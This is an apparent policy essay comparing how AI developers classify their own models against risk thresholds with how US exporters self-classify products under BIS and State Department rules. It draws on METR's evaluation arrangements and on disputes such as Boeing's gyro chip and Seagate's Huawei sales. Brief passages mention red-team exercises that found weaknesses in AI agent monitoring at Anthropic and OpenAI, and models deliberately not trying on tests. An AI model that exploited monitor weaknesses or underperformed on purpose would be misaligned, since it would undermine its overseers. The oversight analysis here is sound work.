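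Companies have often had the right to approve what METR publishes. Sato, who works at METR, listed some of the material missing from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought a company review was reasonable for a report not intended as formal oversight. That defence is fair for an informal evaluation but weaker when a developer cites the evaluation to support its own classification, as Anthropic did with METR's tests of Mythos 5.

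The terms have varied in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's research acceleration on 5 November.

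| Review | What METR received | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information on use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Leave without any public notice, or redact its own private information, but not block the final report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The finished model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Review the text and withhold approval |
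| Misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews with staff | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

Raw reasoning is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before anyone summarises or edits it. It can help a tester see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it decided not to try, which a score alone can't show.

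METR called it a meaningful improvement that companies lost their right of approval in the pilot. It was also unusually frank about the limits that remained. METR had let companies leave silently, partly to keep good relations with them, and it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable, but together they make the report less useful for identifying the most careless company.

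OpenAI still had a right of approval in June, so the pilot had not ended the older arrangement. Anthropic had an even broader right over the October review but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. So a company with a veto can still let serious criticism through. METR expects different terms for future work.

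A veto can mislead readers because they see only the reviews that companies allow to be published. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, six favourable and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reports out of eight, or 75%, when the true share is 60%. If reviewers could announce that companies had blocked two reports, readers could at least take the missing reports into account.

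The right to disclose redactions solves part of the problem. In November, METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended significantly on redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

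On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The company says it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what outside evaluators know. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests can mislead and who don't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

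EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories. METR's November reviews describe a right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader. The difference may be small if the agreed categories cover most of what matters about a model's training.

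The study was much larger than METR's earlier work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 had taken ten working days. For the new study, the researchers examined data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use as well as benchmarks.

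Companies have legitimate security reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. This risk is a good argument for letting evaluators work on the company's own machines.

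### What an outside reviewer can certify

A reviewer who sees the private evidence can certify that a company's argument follows from it and that the public version isn't misleading. Anthropic's formal review process covers both. Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers only where the law requires it or to protect its own legal rights, and reviewers comment publicly on the report's reasoning and redactions. Anthropic's board advises on the choice of reviewers, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

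METR has already done useful work of this kind. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's work. METR published its review nine days after receiving the version it assessed, and found the evidence generally clear. For the report on automated research, METR (2026) recommends reading its original May review rather than the updated one, to see which problems the reviewers found before Anthropic fixed them.

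Confirming that nothing is missing is much harder, because a reviewer who works only from a company's report depends on the company to have run the right tests and included the bad results. Hands-on work can reveal more. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. These exercises tested safeguards, not capability thresholds, but they suggest that even a short period of direct access can turn up problems the company has missed.

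A reviewer also can't easily certify that one company's model is safer than another's. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two reviewers could test the same model with different software and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it might become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point about software is consistent with what developers have found about elicitation.

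Private reviewers cannot obtain some of the evidence. OpenAI's framework notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Government testers may be able to do so, and OpenAI invited some government agencies to test Astra.

Published reviews have also tended to come late. The two November reviews appeared 83 days after Anthropic's August report, and the misalignment review appeared 67 days after it. Under its formal process, Anthropic aims to get comments within 30 days, but that period starts up to a week after the report goes to the board. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

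METR can't overrule anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank examiner represents a regulator that can impose penalties, and the bank can't remove the examiner because it dislikes the findings. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to let it in. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help such evaluators, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

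## How exporters classify their own products

Under US export controls, companies classify their own products using categories the government writes. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) maintains the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which mainly covers commercial products with possible military uses.

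Each entry on the Commerce list has a five-character Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS's *Classify your item* explains how to read one. In 5D002, for instance, 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, D for software, and 002 for a particular entry, which covers many encryption programs. A product that fits no entry gets the label EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and companies can export it to most places without a licence.

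Whether a company needs a licence depends on the product's classification and destination, who is buying it and what they plan to do with it. An ECCN is more like a capability threshold than a risk threshold, because it mostly describes the product, while other rules cover the customer.

### The order of review

A company can't start with whichever entry looks most convenient. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* sets the order, which in outline is:

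1. Check the munitions list. If it describes the product, the State Department's rules apply and the company can ignore the Commerce list.
2. Use the product's general characteristics to find the right category and product group on the Commerce list.
3. Check the entries for items that used to be on the munitions list, such as less sensitive military equipment and spacecraft. These take priority over all other Commerce entries.
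4. Check the catch-all paragraphs in those entries, which cover unnamed parts "specially designed" for the listed items.
5. Go through the other entries in the product group from the beginning.
6. If nothing fits, label the product EAR99.

A product can fit more than one description, and this order generally makes the stricter one win.

The catch-all paragraphs cause much of the difficulty. Suppose a company makes a valve for a listed military aircraft. The definition of "specially designed" initially covers the valve because it is a part for a listed item, but excludes it if, for example, an ordinary civil aircraft already in production uses one with the same function, performance, form and fit. If the military version has a slightly different fit, the company can ask the government to treat the change as insignificant. BIS can confirm the exclusion only if the Commerce, State and Defense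 departments all agree. Otherwise, the valve stays under control by default. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar default for models that might have crossed a threshold.

### Deciding alone

A company that didn't make the product can ask the manufacturer for the product's ECCN. Otherwise it can ask BIS to classify the product or, for most products, classify it itself without asking the government.

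An exporter must generally keep its export records for five years and show them to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on request. A careful company also writes down which entries on the Commerce Control List it considered but rejected, and why, so that it can defend the classification later.

A company can face a civil penalty for an honest mistake, such as when an engineer misreads a data sheet and the company ships a controlled part as EAR99 to a country for which it needed a licence. In Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993), a federal appeals court held that Commerce could impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was doing wrong. Criminal cases require wilful conduct. Good faith can still reduce a civil penalty, but a company whose product is near a control limit has a strong reason to check carefully or ask for an official classification.

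### Asking for an official answer

| Request | Who decides | Time under the rules | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity classification | BIS, with State and Defense for some "specially designed" parts | 14 calendar days | The ECCN, or EAR99 |
| Commodity jurisdiction | DDTC, after consulting Defense and Commerce | First response within 10 working days; the company can ask for faster handling after 45 days | Whether the munitions list covers the product |
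| Advisory opinion | BIS | 30 calendar days | How BIS interprets a rule, or whether a sale needs a licence and is likely to get one |

BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* gives the times for classifications and opinions, and eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests* gives the times for jurisdiction.

A company asking BIS to classify an item has to recommend a classification and explain its reasoning, or describe the ambiguity that prevents it from choosing. It can submit up to six items at once, with brochures and technical specifications. BIS therefore mostly reviews the company's written argument. This works well when the specifications list a chip's speed or the length of an encryption key, but no specification can show whether an AI model could replace a virologist.

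BIS's answer identifies the right entry on the Commerce list, but it is not evidence that the product belongs under Commerce's rules at all. If the munitions list might cover the product, the company should ask DDTC first. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the State Department expects about 300 such requests and allows four hours' work for each.

DDTC considers the product's form, function and performance, along with the history of its design and use. It can also put a product that no munitions entry names under a special category if the product gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. A company that disagrees can appeal to a Deputy Assistant Secretary of State, who has 30 days to answer, and then to an Assistant Secretary. A company that wins may still need a licence from Commerce to export.

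An advisory opinion is less firm, because BIS can still refuse a licence after advising that one is likely. Informal advice is much easier to get. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 35,516 phone and email inquiries in a year, but BIS won't give a definitive classification over the phone.

Official answers have sometimes been late or wrong. The congressional watchdog GAO found in 2002 that Commerce had misclassified some items and missed its deadlines. In the first half of 2007, DDTC took a median of 106 days to settle jurisdiction requests, against a goal of 60. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), which suggests that it is under strain too. The licence figures don't show how long classifications take, but a regulator that AI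 developers had to consult before every release could easily develop a similar backlog.

BIS briefly planned to classify AI models this way. In January 2025, it created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that the entry didn't cover it. The test compared the computation used to train the model with the amount needed to match the best published model on an average of common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a developer that had used 2 × 10²⁶ could classify its model as outside the entry. The entry therefore had the usual strengths and weaknesses of a compute threshold. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

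### An encrypted app

Suppose a US company sells a phone app that stores private files and encrypts them with a standard 256-bit key. Anyone can buy it online for a few dollars.

The company checks the munitions list first. The app has no military purpose and no munitions entry describes it, so the company moves on to the Commerce list and works through the questions in BIS's *Flowchart 1* (2017). The app uses cryptography to keep data confidential, its key is longer than 56 bits, and the encryption works without separate activation. The company hasn't published the source code, and none of the product exclusions applies. The app therefore fits 5D002, the entry for encryption software.

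The exporter next uses BIS's *Flowchart 2* to check whether the product is mass-market. BIS's *Mass market (Section 740.17)* lists the factors officials consider, including the price, the number sold, the skill needed to use the product and the typical customer. A cheap app that anyone can buy should qualify. Its classification then changes from 5D002 to 5D992.c, which has much lighter controls.

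The company gets the lighter classification because of how it sells the app, even though the encryption is no weaker than before. This is reasonable for encryption that people can easily get elsewhere, since controlling one more copy achieves little. But wide distribution of an AI model can make a dangerous ability harder to contain, so developers can't simply copy this rule.

The company must also find out whether BIS has to review the app before export. Under BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the company can classify the app itself and start exporting immediately because the encryption follows a published standard. If the company had invented its own secret encryption method, it would have to submit a classification request with a technical questionnaire. The encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based, would also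 review the request.

The company could then export the app immediately to customers in a group of mostly allied countries, but would have to wait 30 days for most others. If BIS hadn't objected by then, the company could go ahead without waiting for an answer, although BIS can pause the 30-day count while it gets more information. BIS can also ask questions after the 30 days, and can suspend the company's permission if the company doesn't reply within 14 days.

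The last step is the annual self-classification report, which our app doesn't need. BIS dropped the requirement for most mass-market software in 2021, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) explained. BIS's mass-market guidance still describes the report as a condition of self-classification, so a company that relied on the guidance could submit a report it didn't need to file.

Suppose the company also sells a server edition that fails the mass-market test but needs no prior review. This product stays in 5D002, and the company can export it under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. The company must report the product to BIS and the Fort Meade coordinator by 1 February of the following year. BIS's *Annual self-classification* specifies a spreadsheet with 12 columns, including the product's name, manufacturer and ECCN. The company lists each product only once, and if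 nothing has changed the next year, it can confirm that by email. The report shows officials what the company decided but very little of its reasoning.

Some changes would require the company to go back to BIS. If it turned the server edition into a tool for breaking into networks, it would have to request a classification, report its sales twice a year, and get a licence to sell the tool to many foreign governments. It couldn't use the licence exception if it had reason to know that a buyer would attack systems without the owner's permission. Ordinary patches and upgrades to a product that BIS has reviewed don't require a new request, but a change to how its encryption works can.

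These rules became lighter over time. Until 2010, companies had to wait 30 days for a technical review of many less sensitive encryption products. A 2010 rule let them export immediately after registering, if they sent an annual report (Federal Register, 2010). The 2021 change removed the report for most mass-market products. BIS gave companies more freedom after years of reviewing their products, whereas AI developers have mostly started with that freedom, before any regulator has had similar experience of checking their decisions.

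### Is-informed letters

A company can classify its product correctly and still lose the right to export it without a licence. BIS can use an is-informed letter to notify an individual company that it now needs a licence for certain exports because they might support a dangerous use, such as a weapons programme. If officials first give this notice by phone, they must confirm it in writing within two working days.

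BIS used this power in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from exporting its H20 chip to China without a license, and Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic in 2026. Officials can act much faster by letter than by rewriting the control list, which is useful when a technology is changing quickly. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter or BIS changes the general rule. The public may also never see the officials' reasoning.

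### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

For each civil violation, BIS can impose a penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum that started at $300,000 and rises with inflation, whichever is higher. BIS can also ban a company from exporting. In criminal cases, people can go to prison for up to 20 years.

In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, over sales to a company on a US restricted list. BIS described this as the statutory maximum, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million. BIS's other leading examples from this period also involve forbidden customers or smuggling. These cases show that BIS can punish exporters heavily, but they provide little evidence of how often it catches a wrong classification.

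A company that discovers it has misclassified a product can report the mistake to BIS in return for a lower penalty. Suppose the maximum penalty is $2 million. In a serious case, BIS's guidelines allow a starting penalty of up to $2 million if the company didn't report the mistake, but only up to $1 million if it did. A company that expected the highest starting penalty either way and cared only about money would report the mistake only if it thought BIS had more than a 50% chance of finding out.

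The incentive to disclose is usually stronger than that. BIS closes many cases of minor errors with a warning letter or no action, and under guidelines it revised in 2024, deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against a company. If disclosing a violation cut the expected penalty to a tenth, it would make financial sense once the chance of detection passed 10%. Disclosure depends on enforcement, because a company that doesn't expect to get caught has little to gain from a reduced penalty.

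AI developers have copied some parts of this system in their own policies but have no equivalent for many of the parts that involve a regulator.

| Export control | AI developers' practice |
|---|---|
| The government writes the categories | Each developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them |
| Companies follow a set order of review, usually with the stricter entries first | Each developer chooses its own tests and how to weigh them |
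| Many limits are technical, such as key length | Many thresholds use words such as "significantly", with test scores as stand-ins |
| The company usually classifies its own product | The developer usually classifies its own model |
| The company keeps records that BIS can demand | Developers publish system cards and risk reports, but can redact them |
| BIS classifies a product on request | No equivalent in the policies; outside reviewers can comment but can't overrule the developer |
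| DDTC decides whether the munitions list applies | No equivalent; the developer decides which of its thresholds apply |
| BIS gives advisory opinions on its rules | The developer interprets its own policy; at Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Officer's job |
| Some encryption products need a 30-day review before export to most countries | Developers sometimes invite government testers, as OpenAI did for Astra, but their policies set no waiting period for a government review |
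| A change to a reviewed product's encryption can require a new review | Google DeepMind reassesses a later version if it has gained enough ability |
| Companies send BIS a yearly list of some self-classified products | Anthropic publishes a much more detailed risk report every three to six months |
| BIS can require a licence by letter, whatever the classification | No equivalent in the policies, although Commerce can send such a letter to an AI developer |
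| A company can owe a civil penalty for an honest mistake | A developer's own policy imposes no fine |
| Reporting a violation can reduce the penalty | Anthropic and OpenAI have internal channels for reporting breaches, but their policies contain no fine to reduce |

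## Disputed export classifications and what they showed

Exporters and officials have argued over classifications for decades, even though the government writes the categories and will classify a product on request. The disputes described here led to lawsuits, fines or audits, so they left a good public record. They aren't a fair sample of classifications, because a company that classifies its product correctly seldom ends up in court.

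### A book and a disk

In February 1994, the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its munitions controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods. At the time, the munitions list included software that could keep information secret, even if it had no particular military purpose. State answered within three weeks that the book was outside its controls, but warned that the answer did not cover disks containing the code.

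Karn then asked about a disk with the same code, and State classified it as a munition. He lost two appeals within the department, the second 15 months after his request, and then sued.

Federal judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. The law barred courts from reviewing the State Department's designation of an item as a munition. Karn argued that this bar covered only the wording of the munitions list, not the department's decision that a particular disk fell under it. Richey disagreed, partly because otherwise every exporter who got an unwelcome answer could go to court.

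Karn's constitutional claims could still proceed. Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code counted as speech, but found that the government was not restricting the disk because of any ideas it expressed. The government was concerned that foreign intelligence targets could use it to hide their communications. Karn replied that those targets could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey considered this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy that a court should not settle.

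Karn also argued that it was irrational to treat the book and the disk differently, because anyone could type in or scan the printed code. But he conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey found that difference enough to make the distinction rational.

The distinction has some merit, and AI developers use similar reasoning when they ask how much a model adds to what people can already find online. But Richey did not require the government to show how much effort the disk saved, or for whom. A hobbyist might have given up on typing in the code, while a foreign intelligence service would have had to type it only once and could then have copied it freely. A classification based on how much effort a product saves should include an estimate of the effort saved for the people the government is worried about.

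The mathematician Daniel Bernstein did better in court, at least for a while. The State Department had classified his encryption program, Snuffle, as a munition. A district court in California held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* describes how the government moved non-military encryption from State's list to Commerce's in December 1996. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. A federal appeals panel sided with him, and Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules amounted to "a prepublication licensing scheme" (Ninth Circuit, 1999).

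The court later withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules for open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a new decision. Karn's appeal had also ended with his case going back to the lower court, after the move to Commerce's list. Neither case produced a lasting appeals-court ruling on whether the government may license code as it licenses weapons, and in practice exporters got relief because the government changed the rules.

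### The gyro chip in Boeing's jets

The QRS-11 is a gyroscope on a chip, about an inch across, that sold for less than $2,000. It began as a commercial product, and the military adopted it because it was cheap, according to the trade law firm Barnes Richardson's *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues* (2005). Passenger jets used it too. The French company Thales put three of the chips in a backup instrument that shows pilots which way the aircraft is tilting.

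The State Department had decided in 1993 that the chip, which helped guide the Maverick missile, had "significant military utility" and needed a State licence. Boeing started using the instrument in 2000, and Thales apparently warned Boeing about the licence that year. The Seattle Times reported in *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) that Boeing went on to ship 94 jets containing the chip abroad by 2003, including 19 to China, where US law generally barred munitions exports. When State told Boeing to stop, it kept shipping them because its lawyers had advised that State had no authority over the jets.

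Boeing argued that nobody who wanted the chip for a missile would buy a $60 million jet to get it. This is convincing for the jets but not for the spare parts. Barnes Richardson counts 27 spare instruments among the exports. Each held three chips, so someone could have removed 81 chips without buying a jet.

In September 2003, executives from China Southern Airlines arrived in Seattle to collect two 737s and learned that the sale needed a presidential waiver, because the planes' backup instruments contained a chip on the munitions list. President Bush signed one after Boeing lobbied for it. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2004) then moved the chip to the Commerce Department's control when it was part of a civil backup instrument, provided that State confirmed this in writing for each type. The chip on its own stayed on the munitions list.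 Before confirming a type, State would consider whether someone could remove the chip undamaged and put it to significant military use, and how much harm even a few stolen chips could do.

Boeing had largely won the argument about how to classify its jets, but State still pursued it for the earlier shipments and also accused it of misrepresenting facts and making false statements. In March 2006, Boeing agreed to pay $15 million, a quarter of the price of one jet, and to appoint an outside compliance officer for two years. It accepted State's authority to decide what counts as a munition. In the settlement, which Corporate Crime Reporter quotes, Boeing also acknowledged the seriousness of the charges and expressed regret.

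Other manufacturers had the same chip and handled it differently. In The Herald's *Chips are down* (2005), an Airbus spokeswoman says the company went to "a great deal of expense to play by the rules", and a Sikorsky executive describes switching to a gyroscope that State accepted. Barnes Richardson concluded that exporters should follow an official classification even if they and their lawyers think it is wrong. That is prudent for the exporter and fairer to competitors. If Boeing could have acted on its own view until the rule changed, Airbus and Sikorsky would have paid extra for complying.

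### Two departments, two answers

An official classification can also be wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined how Commerce handled companies' requests to classify their products. Under White House guidance, Commerce was supposed to consult State and Defense if an item had been designed for military use or derived from an item designed for that use. Over four years, Commerce consulted them on 40 of the 12,457 requests it completed.

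The departments agreed that 12 of those 40 involved munitions and nine belonged to Commerce. Another 18 needed a formal ruling from State, and one company withdrew its request. Commerce already had reason to doubt these cases, so they don't show how many of the other 12,417 it got wrong.

GAO found 253 more requests that seemed to meet Commerce's own criteria for consulting the others. Commerce disputed this. In 212 of these cases, Commerce had not classified the product. It had told the company that the product was a munition or that the company should ask State, but it hadn't told State. Several of these companies then failed to register with State as the law required. In the other 41 cases, Commerce classified the product without consulting anyone.

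One maker of explosive detectors got a classification from Commerce that let it export to most countries without a licence. A competitor was selling the same kind of device under State's slower licensing process and losing business. The competitor complained to State, which ruled that the detectors were munitions. The error might have gone unnoticed without that complaint. About two-thirds of Commerce's classifications were for products that generally needed no licence to most destinations, so no official would have had a reason to look at them again.

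Commerce replied that its reviewers had enough experience and that more consultation would cause delays. It was already slow, meeting its 14-day deadline only 13% of the time. When Commerce and Defense both advised State on whether an item was a munition, they disagreed in 35% of cases, and those cases took a median of 51 extra days. One company waited more than a year for a ruling and could not compete for a large contract in China as a result. State eventually decided that the product fell under Commerce's jurisdiction.

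The departments corrected the delays more readily than the lack of consultation. GAO's records show that they carried out three of its 11 recommendations, all about staff and resources. They did not carry out the other eight, including one to agree on when Commerce must consult the other departments. GAO's *Export Controls* (2007) warned that unclear responsibility let exporters, rather than the government, determine which restrictions applied. It also described how investigators carried out searches because Commerce had said some missile-related equipment needed a licence. Commerce later decided that it didn't, and the investigators closed the case.

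By 2010, State had five people working on these rulings instead of one, and the median time had fallen from 118 days to 36, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2010). Commerce had also amended its rules to make clear that its classifications don't settle whether a product is a munition. This removed a source of confusion, but the two lists still overlapped, and exporters still bore the risk of following Commerce's answer and breaking State's rules.

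Commerce's reviewers decided when they needed a second opinion, and they almost never thought they needed one. AI developers' policies have the same weakness. For example, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if a model has crossed the AI-research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it.

### Seagate's reading of a new rule

In August 2020, Commerce tightened its controls on foreign-made products sold to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The underlying rule is the foreign direct product rule, which the law firm Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine Largest Penalty Ever Against Seagate* (2023) calls a set of complex restrictions that reach products made entirely outside the United States. Such a product can need a US licence because of the technology or equipment used to make it.

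Seagate decided that the rule didn't cover the hard drives it made in China and Thailand. Free Malaysia Today's *US says Seagate may have flouted laws with Huawei deals* (2022) explains the disagreement, citing an unnamed person. Seagate thought the rule applied only if the drive itself was the direct product of US semiconductor technology, or of equipment based on that technology. Commerce thought it applied if such equipment had made any component of the drive, however early in the process. If a factory used a US-designed tool to make a small chip inside the drive, the drive would need a licence on Commerce's reading but not on Seagate's.

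Seagate kept selling hard drives to Huawei after its competitors stopped, and became what AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* describes as Huawei's "Key Strategic Supplier". WTTL's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations* reports 429 alleged violations and about 7.4 million drives in just over 13 months. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, Seagate told investors in October 2022 that it believed it had complied with all relevant export laws.

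Six months later, Seagate settled for $300 million, to be paid in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. BIS (2023) called this the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history. Thompson Hine's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Civil Penalty Related to Exports to Huawei* (2023) adds that Seagate admitted the conduct and accepted several years of audits. BIS also imposed a five-year export ban but suspended it, which gave Seagate a strong reason to keep to the terms.

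No court ruled on Seagate's reading of the rule, so the settlement doesn't prove that the reading was unreasonable. A company that depends on US technology might settle even a case it expected to win, since losing could mean an immediate export ban. But Seagate had good reason to doubt its reading in 2020. The rule was new, the orders were large, and its competitors had stopped selling. It could have asked BIS for an advisory opinion before continuing.

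When a rule is ambiguous, the company with the most lenient interpretation can take the business that others give up. BIS estimated that the penalty was about twice Seagate's profits from the sales. A company that cared only about money would have expected to gain from the sales if it thought the chance of such a penalty was below about 50%. Regulators can reduce this temptation by publishing their interpretation before a company builds a large business on a different one.

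### The "specially designed" test

For years, both control lists covered parts designed for other listed products but had no common, detailed definition of such parts. This led to a dispute over microchips made by Aeroflex, an electronics company. A munitions entry covered microchips that met all five technical conditions, and Aeroflex's met only one. The company asked Commerce, which apparently agreed that the chips fell outside both lists' specific entries. State thought they were "specifically designed or modified" for spacecraft, and in 2013 Aeroflex settled for $8 million. Satellites can also use chips designed for other purposes. The lawyer Clif Burns pointed out on Export Law Blog that, for most of Aeroflex's chips, State's only apparent evidence was that satellites used them.

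A reform that took effect in October 2013 kept the phrase "specially designed" but gave it a step-by-step definition. Under Commerce's version, the exporter first checks whether either of two broad descriptions, known as catches, applies:

- The product has properties, resulting from its development, that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the control entry.
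- The product is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed product.

If neither catch applies, the product isn't specially designed. If either does, a part or other item of the kinds named in the second catch can still be excluded under any of six releases. The State Department's version has the first five releases, with small differences.

| Release | What the exporter has to show | Example |
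|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling | The government has already placed the part outside the "specially designed" controls | A pump that State and Commerce have reviewed and released |
| Simple hardware | It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar item | A bolt that fits only a fighter jet |
| Civil equivalent | It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that has reached production | A valve that an ordinary airliner also uses |
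| Developed for both | Its developers knew it would serve both controlled and uncontrolled products | A connector for military and civil radios |
| General purpose | Its developers had no particular product or type of product in mind | A standard power supply |
| Developed for ordinary products | Its developers intended it only for uncontrolled or lightly controlled products | A car sensor that an army later buys |

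Suppose a company makes a cooling fan for a controlled military radio. The second catch applies because the fan is for use in the radio. The fan isn't simple hardware and the government hasn't ruled on it, so neither of those releases applies. If an ordinary office computer already in production uses the same fan, the civil-equivalent release applies and the fan is not specially designed. If no such product exists, the company has to look at why it developed the fan.

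For the last three releases, the company needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. An engineer's later recollection that the fan was always meant for office computers too isn't enough. This requirement makes it harder to invent a product's history after an inquiry starts, but it penalises companies that have lost the records for old products.

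Under this test, State would not have needed to show that Aeroflex had designed the disputed chips for satellites, only that they were for use in a listed satellite. Aeroflex would then have had to find a release, perhaps by identifying an uncontrolled product that used the same chip. The test is stricter at the start, but companies know in advance what evidence can release a product from control.

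The "specially designed" test would have helped Boeing less, because the State Department had already ruled on the gyro chip and Boeing was challenging the department's authority over the finished jet. The test also can't settle disputes about products that a list describes without those words. Even where it applies, people can disagree about which properties are "peculiarly responsible" for a product's performance.

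There is little evidence of how well the test works. In 2024, the trade lawyer Giovanna Cinelli told a congressional commission that companies still often struggled to classify products under the two lists. She argued for a single list with clear technical limits, so that exporters wouldn't need "an engineer, a lawyer and an economist", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The Obama administration had proposed a single list in 2010, but the two lists remain. Cinelli's clients probably bring her the difficult cases, so her experience doesn't show how often ordinary exporters make mistakes. GAO had found in 2007 that neither department systematically assessed its own controls, so there is no good baseline for comparison. The test has probably made it easier to classify simple parts such as washers, but it is unclear whether it has reduced errors overall.

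### What caused the disputes

The disputes had several causes, and a better definition addresses only one of them. Another is incorrect or missing facts, since officials can misclassify a product under even a well-worded rule if they don't know what is inside it. Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties* reports that, besides Boeing, two companies that had handled the gyro chip, Goodrich and L-3 Communications, paid $7 million to settle with State. State alleged that the two had left important facts out of a request for a ruling.

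| Cause | Export disputes | Similar problem in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Aeroflex's chips; Seagate's drives | How many kinds of expert a model must replace to cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold |
| Wrong or missing facts | The request by Goodrich and L-3 | Broken test tools or poor elicitation that hide what a model can do |
| Agencies that disagree | The explosive detectors; Aeroflex's chips | METR and Anthropic disagreeing about whether a staff survey was sufficient evidence |
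| Rules that changed | Encryption; the gyro chip in civil instruments; sales to Huawei | Anthropic revising CB-2 two weeks before it released Mythos 5 |

Karn's case doesn't fit neatly into any row. The munitions list clearly covered encryption software, and the parties mostly agreed on what was on the disk. Karn's main objection was that controlling it made no sense, and Boeing's complaint was partly the same. Clearer wording can't resolve a disagreement about whether something should be controlled. The government eventually resolved both disputes by changing the rule.

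A rule change can either correct a mistake or excuse one. The State Department's 2004 amendment did not erase Boeing's liability for earlier shipments, so Boeing couldn't escape a penalty by winning the policy argument later. An AI developer writes its own thresholds and can revise one before it classifies a model. Outsiders therefore need to know when the developer made the change and which test results it had already seen.

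### Where the comparison with AI fails

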